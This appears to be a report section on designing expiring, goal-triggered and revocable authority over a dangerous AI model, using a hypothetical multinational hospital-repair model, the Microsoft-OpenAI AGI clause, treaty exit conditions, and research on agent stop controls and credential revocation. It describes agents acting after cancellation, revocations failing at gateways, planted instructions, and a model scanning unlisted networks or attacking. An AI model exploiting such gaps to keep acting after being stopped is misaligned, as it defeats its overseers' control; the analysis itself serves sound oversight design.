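The table omits the risk that after four uneventful renewals, officials will sign the fifth without reading anything, so the expiry date no longer provides any protection. This would be less likely if, before each vote, each party's engineers had to check a one-page report on what the model did in the past month.

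### Grace periods

A chip that halts the moment its allowance runs out could leave a hospital machine half repaired. The parties may therefore want a grace period, a short time after expiry when some work can continue. The grace period should allow less than the original authority did, because otherwise it only extends the deadline. For the hospital model, 72 hours would probably be enough to finish or undo installations already in progress and to restore any machine that is out of service. The model would not look for new flaws or start new repairs.

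The grace period should begin automatically, because a vote to start it would fail in the same circumstances as the vote to renew. It should also be impossible to extend. Otherwise, a party that wanted to keep the model working but couldn't win a renewal could keep extending the grace period instead.

A grace period also weakens a party's threat to withhold an essential signature. Without it, that party can wait until the last hour, when a repair is under way, and demand a concession. The grace period lets the hospital finish the repair safely, so the others lose only future work if they refuse the demand.

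The hardware has to allow for the grace period too. If the chips run on one-day licences, the parties should sign three spare licences for each chip in advance. While the chips are using the spares, the protected program that counts the parties' votes should let the model only finish work it has already started. At the end of the whole mandate, the three-day grace period should fall within the 180 days, so that the model starts its last new repair by day 177 and the chips have no licences left after day 180.

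## Authority that ends when a goal is met

The hospital mandate ends on day 180 whether or not the hospitals still need it. If the model has repaired almost all the machines by day 110, the parties will spend another ten weeks guarding a dangerous system that has little left to do. They could add a trigger that ends the authority early, such as the repair of 95% of the machines.

A trigger is harder to write than a date, because people can disagree about whether the event has happened. A usable one needs:

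- a definition of the goal, precise enough that two honest engineers would usually agree whether a given machine counts as repaired;
- a measurement, such as a test on a random sample of machines;
- a judge who looks at the results and decides;
- a deadline for the judge, and a rule for what happens if the judge misses it;
- a backstop date, on which the authority ends even if nobody has reached the goal or can measure it.

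The best-known trigger in the AI industry lacked most of these for years.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and wanted to keep such systems out of its investors' hands. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that AGI would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

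The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft's access ran only through 2030, even if AGI was not reached.

The rest of the trigger was weak. The charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts, how an AI system must outperform people at it, or how much of it is "most", and the board had published no test. The board also belonged to one side of the contract, and three of its six members in November 2023 were OpenAI executives. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer whom VentureBeat consulted, cited one safeguard, that most directors were supposed to hold no equity in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting the board decide, but warned that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

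Microsoft had much more to lose from a declaration of AGI than OpenAI did. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Microsoft could keep the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI, which The Information revealed in December 2024. According to that report, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from an early declaration, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029 (The Decoder,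 *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*). The definition also made some commercial sense, since the investors' rights would end at about the time the technology could generate the profits they were owed.

But profit is a poor measure of what an AI system can do. A very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, and a system that did outperform them might earn little if competitors had one too. The test also required judgment, because OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits. Someone would have had to forecast them, and the two companies would have had reasons to bias the forecast in opposite directions.

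It is uncertain how much would have depended on the forecast, because the companies had not published the contract and accounts of it conflict. The Decoder also cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the clause threatened Microsoft much less than most reports suggested.

### A panel, and then fixed dates

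In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, the companies changed how they would determine whether AGI had been reached. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

They also reduced what a declaration of AGI would end. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. This research included confidential methods for developing models, as well as models intended only for internal use. It excluded model weights and the code for running models, and Microsoft would keep its rights to those. Verification would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and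 OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of revenue.

Treating methods and models separately was sensible. A company with a licence for a finished model can keep selling it, while one that also has the methods can build the next model without its partner. OpenAI therefore had more reason to withdraw the methods than the models at AGI. Because Microsoft would keep the models whatever the panel decided, a mistaken decision would have harmed it much less than under the old contract.

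The panel only partly solved the problem of OpenAI judging a question in which it had a stake. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but nothing in the published terms let it open an inquiry if OpenAI declared nothing. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare early, since verification would let it keep about $2 billion more of every $10 billion in revenue. But it might also have had reasons to wait, such as fear that an announcement would bring stricter regulation, and then nobody could have forced it to declare.

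It remained unclear how the panel would work and which definition of AGI it would use, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The companies announced no deadline for the panel's decision and no date on which the payments would stop if AGI never came.

OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later the companies dropped both. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but other companies can now get licences too. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase, and from the lack of any mention of AGI in the announcement, that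 the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI no longer has a duty to announce AGI.

Cloud sales, not AGI, were the immediate reason for the new talks. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information.

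For the payments, a date and a cap are better than the old trigger because both companies can now plan and neither has to argue about what counts as AGI. But by switching to dates, the companies gave up the clause's original goal of keeping AGI away from investors. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about four more years.

### When a treaty should stop limiting AI

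Governments that agree to limit AI development face the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and they think this could take decades. Someone will have to determine when developers have reached that point.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible exit conditions. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. The cap rises when the signatories satisfy a condition, so they leave the agreement in steps.

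Finke reviewed nine earlier treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that ends when a stated goal is met. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to withdraw while the treaty is still in force.

Finke's most important criterion is accuracy, meaning how well a condition captures whether the danger has really passed, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Next come sovereignty, which is how much freedom the condition leaves each country, and verifiability. (Finke also rates precedent but gives it the least weight.)

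| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | The cap may outlast the danger. |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Developers can prepare to race once the cap ends, and can lobby before the vote on extending it. |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Others may reject the reason, as many did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. |
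| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Safety under the cap is weak evidence of safety without it. |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become very powerful compared with a single member. |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody knows how best to measure it. |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | The parties may fail to agree on them. |

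No condition rates highly for both accuracy and verifiability. The $100 billion definition of AGI had the same weakness, because the companies chose a goal that was easier to measure but further from what they cared about.

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether lifting the cap would make a catastrophe substantially more likely. This is the right question, but governments may not accept the council's answer. For example, they might worry more than the experts about unemployment and less about rogue AI. They would also see the council's decision as a loss of sovereignty.

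A narrower technical test would leave the council less discretion, but a system can pass such a test without being safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

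Counting incidents seems more objective, but requiring zero incidents might keep the cap in place forever. The AI Risk Repository, a public database that Finke cites, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the parties allowed some incidents, they would have to agree on how many and how serious. A government that wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

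Finke quotes three exit conditions from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong control over misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. As quoted, none of them is a usable trigger, because someone would have to judge what counts as "established", "strong" and "due", and would need a test to do so.

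The third condition could also create a hidden veto. Finke warns that if the agreement can't end until a particular country takes part in the project, that country gains considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force. However few votes it has, it can stop the agreement from ending by staying out. A country that is behind in AI might do so because the cap holds back its rivals more than itself, or it might demand money or chips in return for joining. A smaller country with no seat on the council would gain much more from such a condition than the United States or China, which would each already have a veto on a council of two. The negotiators could avoid this problem by requiring, for example, any eight of ten named countries to join, or by treating a fair offer of membership as enough.

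A cap can also become less effective even if no one changes it. Scher and colleagues expect algorithms and data to improve, so new models trained with 10²⁴ operations would be more capable each year. The parties would need to lower the cap regularly to prevent the same level of danger.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The model for this two-stage plan is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised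 to study damage to the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. In the AI agreement, the limits would apply from the start, and only the exit conditions would come later.

Unlike the day-180 deadline, which stops a dangerous model, the five-year deadline would end a cap on dangerous training. A government that wants to resume training could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that it might be enough for only some signatories to agree to move to the next phase. The treaty should also let some signatories extend the cap, so that it stays in place if there is a deadlock.

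### Repairing 95% of the hospital machines

The hospital parties' goal is much easier to measure. But "95% of machines repaired" still needs a precise definition, because engineers keep finding new flaws and hospitals keep buying machines. A machine should count as repaired if none of the flaws on an agreed list can be exploited on it, and the parties should settle both that list and the list of machines before each test.

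Otherwise someone can meet the goal by redefining it. Suppose the three countries have 20,000 machines in total and the model has repaired 18,600, or 93%. If an official removes 422 unrepaired machines from the list as "obsolete", the share rises to 95%, although the hospitals may still be using all 422.

The overall share can also reach the target while one country remains badly protected. Say A has 10,000 of the machines, B 6,000 and C 4,000. If the model has repaired 99% of the machines in A and B but only 79% in C, the overall share is exactly 95%, and the mandate would end with 840 of C's machines unrepaired. A and B might be happy to stop paying at that point, and with D they would have enough votes to refuse C an extension.

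For the hospitals, the better of the two rules is to require 95% in each country instead. Each government could then keep the mandate going by leaving its own machines unrepaired, just as a country in Finke's example could keep a treaty in force by staying out of the global project, but day 180 limits how long anyone can delay.

Testing every machine would take too long, so the judge would test a random sample. The most obvious rule is to declare success if at least 95% of the sample passes. In a sample of 200, that means no more than ten unrepaired machines. If the true share of repaired machines is 93%, an average sample contains 14 unrepaired ones, but the number typically varies by three to four. About 17% of samples would therefore contain ten or fewer, and the judge would wrongly declare success.

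With a sample of 1,000, success means finding no more than 50 unrepaired machines. The sample would contain 70 on average, and that number would typically vary by only about eight, so the chance of wrongly showing success falls below 1%.

If the true share is exactly 95%, about half of all samples will reach 95%, however large they are. To be confident that the true share is at least 95%, the parties have to require more than 95% in the sample. The last column below uses a pass mark of 962 out of 1,000.

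| True share repaired | Chance of success, 190 of 200 | Chance of success, 950 of 1,000 | Chance of success, 962 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 17% | under 1% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 58% | 54% | 4% |
| 96% | 82% | 95% | 41% |
| 97% | 96% | almost 100% | 94% |

The higher pass mark makes it unlikely that the mandate ends too soon, but it sometimes keeps the model running longer than necessary. If the true share is 96%, the parties have reached their goal but will still fail the test 59% of the time. Which error is worse depends on whether they worry more about unrepaired machines or about the model. The higher mark is the better choice because, with a backstop on day 180, running a closely watched model for a few extra weeks seems preferable to leaving hospitals exposed.

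The number of tests matters as well as the sample size. If the true share stays at 93%, four tests, each on a new sample of 200, have about a 52% chance of producing at least one false success. A party that wants to finish early could therefore keep demanding tests until one passes. To prevent this, the parties should fix the test dates in advance, perhaps days 90, 120 and 150, and use the large sample each time.

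### Choosing a judge and handing over in stages

The parties will probably disagree about when to stop. A government whose hospitals are finished saves money if the mandate ends early, while one whose hospitals are last in line wants more time. D also gains from delay if it charges by the month. None of these parties should therefore be the only judge of whether the goal has been met.

The model should not check its own repairs, because it may well miss the same flaws it missed when making them. The parties should hire an outside testing firm that all four approve and pay equally, and that has no other business with any of them. The firm would choose machines at random after the lists are fixed and test a copy of each for the listed flaws. It would tell the four parties only how many machines failed in each country, and would give the details to the government responsible, as with other unrepaired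 flaws.

Some machines will be hard to test, because a hospital can't spare them or refuses to let the testers in. The firm should count these as unrepaired. If it left them out, a hospital could raise its score by refusing access to its worst machines.

The firm might have ten days to report. If the report is late, the mandate should continue until the next test date, since the model would otherwise stop because of a delay unrelated to the repairs. This rule gives anyone who wants more time a reason to obstruct the testers, but day 180 limits what they can gain.

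The parties could also end the model's authority in stages, so that not everything depends on one result. When the firm finds that 80% of the machines in a country are repaired, the model could stop looking for new flaws there and only repair those it has already found. Hospital staff would take over the search with ordinary tools. At 95%, the 72-hour grace period would begin in that country. If the 80% result were wrong, the hospitals would lose the model's help in finding new flaws but not its repairs. Each stage requires more testing and gives the parties another threshold to argue about, so two stages are probably enough.

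Even if the parties correctly find that 95% of the machines are repaired, up to 1,000 remain unrepaired, and an intruder may need only one. The parties should therefore add a condition that all machines used to dispense medicines or monitor patients are repaired or disconnected. There are few enough of these to test every one rather than a sample.

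## Withdrawing authority early, and what remains afterwards

A party may want authority to end before the hospitals are repaired and before day 180. Suppose A's engineers see from the log on day 70 that the model has scanned a network that is on no party's list. A might want to halt the model, revoke the rights of the party that ordered the scan, or leave the project. These acts have different consequences, so each needs its own rule.

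| Act | Who can do it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model | Any one party, with three of the four needed to restart | None |
| Removing one party's authority | The other three together, on grounds listed in the agreement | None for a 14-day suspension, but permanent removal also needs an outside arbitrator's finding |
| Leaving with a contribution | The party itself | 30 days |

The accused party can't have a vote on its own removal, because it would always block the decision. But if the other three could remove it for any reason, they could remove a party just for voting against them. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for removal, such as copying the weights or tampering with the log, and a suspension should end after 14 days unless the arbitrator confirms the breach.

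The arbitrator will need the records. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended or retired), so that withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't delete the evidence of what it did. Suspending a party should likewise remove its authority but preserve the records of its actions.

### One party or two to stop the model

If any of the four parties can stop the model, one party's bad decision is enough to halt it. Suppose each party has a 1% chance each month of making an unjustified request to stop, independently of the others. Four parties over six months give 24 chances for such a request, so the probability of at least one unjustified halt is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%.

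If two parties must request a halt in the same month, the probability of an unjustified halt falls to about 0.06% a month and 0.35% over six months, which is 60 times lower. The real figure would be higher if one false report could alarm two parties at once.

The two-party rule fails when only one party sees a real danger. The table shows how often each rule would stop the model in time if each party independently had the same chance of noticing the danger.

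| Chance that each party notices | One party can stop | Two parties must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 35% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 97% |

In the hospital case, a danger visible to only one party is quite likely, because only B is allowed to read the details of unrepaired flaws in B's hospitals. If B discovered that the model was turning one of those flaws into an attack, it would have to either persuade a second party without showing the evidence or reveal a flaw it was trying to keep secret.

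Whether 21% is too high depends on how much harm a halt does. Suppose the chance of a real danger during the six months is 1%, and each party has a 50% chance of noticing it. Compared with the two-party rule, one-party stopping adds 21 percentage points to the chance of an unjustified halt and 0.25 points to the chance of catching a real danger. One-party stopping is therefore worth having if missing the danger would do more than about 84 times as much harm as an unnecessary halt. A halt might delay repairs by two days, while a model attacking hospital networks could kill people, so one party should be enough to order a halt.

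The rule would still let one party stop the model again every time the other three restarted it. For a week after such a restart, that party should need a second party's support to stop the model. It then couldn't stop the model alone that week even if it saw a new danger, which is a real drawback but probably an acceptable one.

### Why cancelling a credential doesn't stop an agent

When A orders a stop, the servers can first cancel the credential the agents work under. Several things may continue anyway. A repair may be waiting in a queue that checked the credential yesterday. A sub-agent may have its own credential, or a server may be relying on a saved copy of the old permission. An installation may be too far along for anyone to call back. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also retain saved results from a source it can no longer open.

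*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. None of the six fully prevented further activity after an operator cancelled a task or rejected an action. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, but in all five the request paused only its own branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead while the operator was still deciding. Some cancelled tasks also completed an action after the framework had reported the cancellation.

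These were small programs built to expose the problem. When Khan had real AI models drive the frameworks, actions got through in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and the problem appeared only when someone planted instructions that caused it. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

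A stop order can also fail to arrive. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, the sender queues it, a receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, every gateway (a server that checks actions) enforces it, and no forbidden action takes effect.

The researchers built a network with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the sender to have worked. But its four gateways accepted all 112 actions assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat on newly installed machines. The figure of 112 depends on how the researchers divided the actions among the gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults happen.

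In another test, an AI agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. After the revocation, it made 145 changes to files and databases when the link was cut, but the gateways refused everything it tried when the link was working. Evidence from the first four stages can't distinguish these two situations. A party that orders a stop should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway, then check the hospital machines for further changes.

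### Proving that an agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can't cause anything new. They call this state "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original source of authority, which in B's hospital is the repair grant, and work under other grants may continue. For the repair grant, the protocol would run as follows:

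1. A central record retires the grant. From that moment nobody can issue or extend authority under it, although agents that already have authority can still act. The same entry fixes the list of servers to check and the messages still in transit.
2. The software finds everything that is running on the retired grant, including agents, credentials, queued jobs and timers.
3. Each server that can carry out an action puts up a fence, which means it refuses the retired grant from then on. It then writes a receipt for each action it had accepted before the fence went up.
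4. The servers account for every message between them. Each message has a unique number and needs one record of its sending and one of its end (accepted, refused or expired). Without this step, two servers could both have empty queues while a job was travelling from one to the other.
5. Each server signs a report on its fence, its remaining work and its messages.
6. A program combines the reports and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the grant can cause no new action, "not quiescent" that some work is still live, and "indeterminate" that evidence is missing or contradictory. A long silence from a server never counts as proof that it has stopped.

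A job that depends on the retired grant can continue if another current grant covers it. The software has to switch the job to that grant in one recorded step, without expanding the job's scope.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, and all came out as they had specified. In the most informative ones, an agent had already scheduled an action. The action took effect both times when they only cancelled the task, and also when they retired the grant without a fence. With the fence in place, the server refused the action both times, and again after a restart and when a second program was working from out-of-date information. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

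This is good evidence that the fence is essential, but not that the protocol works in a real network, because the tests used no outside service and the "actions" were harmless entries in a local file. Zhu and Wang also prove that the verdict "quiescent" is never wrong under their assumptions, which include a complete list of servers and honest fences. Honest fences are a doubtful assumption between governments. If C runs the server in its own hospital, C could have it sign a false report.

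If nobody can reach a server, the verdict remains indeterminate, possibly forever. The hospital parties would then have to disconnect the server or wait for its credentials to expire, which is a good reason to make credentials short-lived.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Agents can also receive authority from more than one organisation. Suppose A's and B's coordinating agents both delegate work to a testing agent that D runs, and the testing agent passes some of it to a reporting agent. If A withdraws its delegation, the testing and reporting agents should continue working for B.

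A common method cancels an agent and everything below it, which here would stop B's work. Another cancels only the agents in one organisation's own systems, so it can miss agents elsewhere that have no other source of authority. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation instead. Let G be the network of delegations, e the withdrawn one, and reach(G) the set of agents that some valid chain connects to a source of authority. An agent should lose authority if it is in reach(G) but not in reach(G without e). In the example, no agent loses authority, because a chain through B still reaches both the testing agent and the reporting agent.

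Liu, Yu and Jiang replayed 500 runs of 25 workflows they had built in LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals, an agent had another source of authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority every time, while cancelling everything below the point of withdrawal never did. In another 880, the withdrawal should have reached agents in another organisation, and the method limited to one organisation missed agents every time. VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't send them the withdrawal, so the broken link between receiver and gateways would make it fail too.

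If A and B withdraw at the same time, the software has to remove both delegations before it works out which agents are still connected. If it handles each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other delegation is still valid, and the testing agent keeps working even though nobody authorizes it any longer. In random networks, this shortcut missed agents in about 21% of such cases.

VERA also assumes that one source of authority is enough, and its designers say that a k-of-n rule needs a different calculation. Suppose A, B and C approved the repair grant under a three-of-four rule, and A then withdraws. The two remaining approvals aren't enough. Zhu and Wang's design could handle this by listing the four groups of three parties that can authorise a task. Once A withdraws, only the group of B, C and D can support the grant, so the work has to stop unless D approves it. None of Zhu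 and Wang's 17 tests used such a rule.

### A revocation that no veto could block

Software can enforce a withdrawal of authority while the parties are still arguing about whether it was valid. The United Nations faced the opposite problem with Iran, where a revocation formally took effect but two powerful members refused to recognise it.

In July 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear agreement between Iran, six other countries and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. If Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators therefore included a "snapback", which made deliberate use of the reverse veto that had once kept the Iraq sanctions in force. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

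1. A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can complain to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve the matter.
2. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
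4. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

Once a participant had given notice, any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but none could veto their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing, among other things, a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the Security Council's fifteen votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline also got four votes, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025). The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September.

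Iran, Russia and China reply that the notice was void, and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. They argue that the three European countries acted in bad faith, skipped the joint commission's full procedure, and had broken the agreement themselves by going along with American sanctions after the United States left it in 2018. Sedehi (2026) examines these arguments in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The resolution requires only a notice to the Council, but the agreement attached to it describes the longer procedure. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had once used the same procedural argument against Iran. The argument about the Europeans' own breaches is weaker, since the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept such reasoning.

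Russia and China couldn't veto the snapback, but they could obstruct its enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either country can block its decisions. In September 2026 it still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed another year for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor compliance, although eleven Security Council members voted for it. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions that France, Germany, Britain and the United States might set up their own monitoring team.

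The hospital parties could use a milder snapback for permitted uses. If A complained that attacking test copies was too dangerous, the permission would end after five days unless three parties voted to keep it. A couldn't force that result alone, as a permanent member of the Security Council could. The agreement should specify who may complain, what they must do first and who decides whether a complaint is valid. The monitoring should continue without another vote. In the hospital case, each party can already read the log by itself.

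### When a party leaves

In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Most of the other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. An agreement should therefore specify which rights a departing party loses, and when. If B leaves the hospital project, it should keep its emergency stop and access to the log until the model can no longer reach any of B's machines.

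B's departure also affects how the voting rule works. If the other three still need three approvals, each gains a veto, and on the figures used earlier only 86% of proper requests succeed, down from 98.6%. If they need two, 99.3% succeed, but misuse gets through in 0.7% of cases, about 15 times as often as with four parties. Keeping the threshold at three is safer for this model, since the parties can resubmit a request that failed because an official was away. The parties should set the threshold in the original agreement, because once B has left, each will prefer whichever rule gives it more power.

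B can take back its staff, its unspent money and any computers it lent. It can't take back records that D used to train the model, because they have already affected the weights, and the only sure way to remove their influence is to train again without them. Compensation is usually more realistic than retraining. If the project can't run without a contribution, such as the building, the others should have the right to rent it until day 180, so that its owner can't win arguments by threatening to leave.

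### What outlasts revocation

None of the methods above can stop a party that already has a usable copy of the weights, so the parties keep the weights encrypted.

A model that a party has trained on the shared model's answers is harder to deal with, because it has its own weights and may run on ordinary computers. Its owner can also claim it was trained on public data. The log can show that B collected 50,000 answers, but not what B did with them. The agreement should therefore define a derived model in advance, for example as any model trained on the shared model's answers, and require the parties to declare any they have.

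No procedure can erase what staff have learned. An engineer who has worked with the model for months will still know how it looks for flaws. The most dangerous knowledge concerns unrepaired flaws that B's hospitals share with A's. During B's 30-day notice period, the parties should tell the software's maker about any such flaw and repair the affected machines first.

Actions completed before authority is withdrawn also remain in effect. Zhu and Wang's verdict applies only to new actions, and undoing an old one requires new authority. This is helpful when the action was a good repair, because reversing it would bring back the flaw.

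The parties have four main ways to settle what is left:

| Method | What it achieves | Where it fails | Best use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with proof | Attestation can show that a particular machine has erased a file | Nothing can show that no other copy exists | Weights that never left protected hardware |
| Returned keys | The departing party gives up its share of the key | It may have copied the share first | One party leaving while the others continue |
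| Continuing licence | The departing party may keep using something within agreed limits | Someone has to keep checking the limits | Declared derived models, and repairs |
| Agreed division | Each party takes part of the property | Giving everyone a copy of the weights would multiply the danger | Chips and money |

Returning a key share gives little protection by itself, because B could secretly keep a copy and still open the old file with any two of the others. The remaining parties should encrypt the weights again under a new key, give B no share of it, and destroy the old file.

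Licensing derived models is often more practical than requiring their deletion. B has little reason to declare a model it would then have to delete, and the others may never find it. B has more reason to declare the model if it may keep it to defend its own hospitals, provided it allows inspections. But if a derived model can attack networks nearly as well as the original, B should have to delete it, even though the others can't fully verify the deletion.

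When the whole project ends, any two parties can make the weights unrecoverable by destroying their key shares. If B destroys its own share, only one of the other three needs to do the same, regardless of what the rest claim to have done. This works only if nobody saved the decrypted weights while the model was running.
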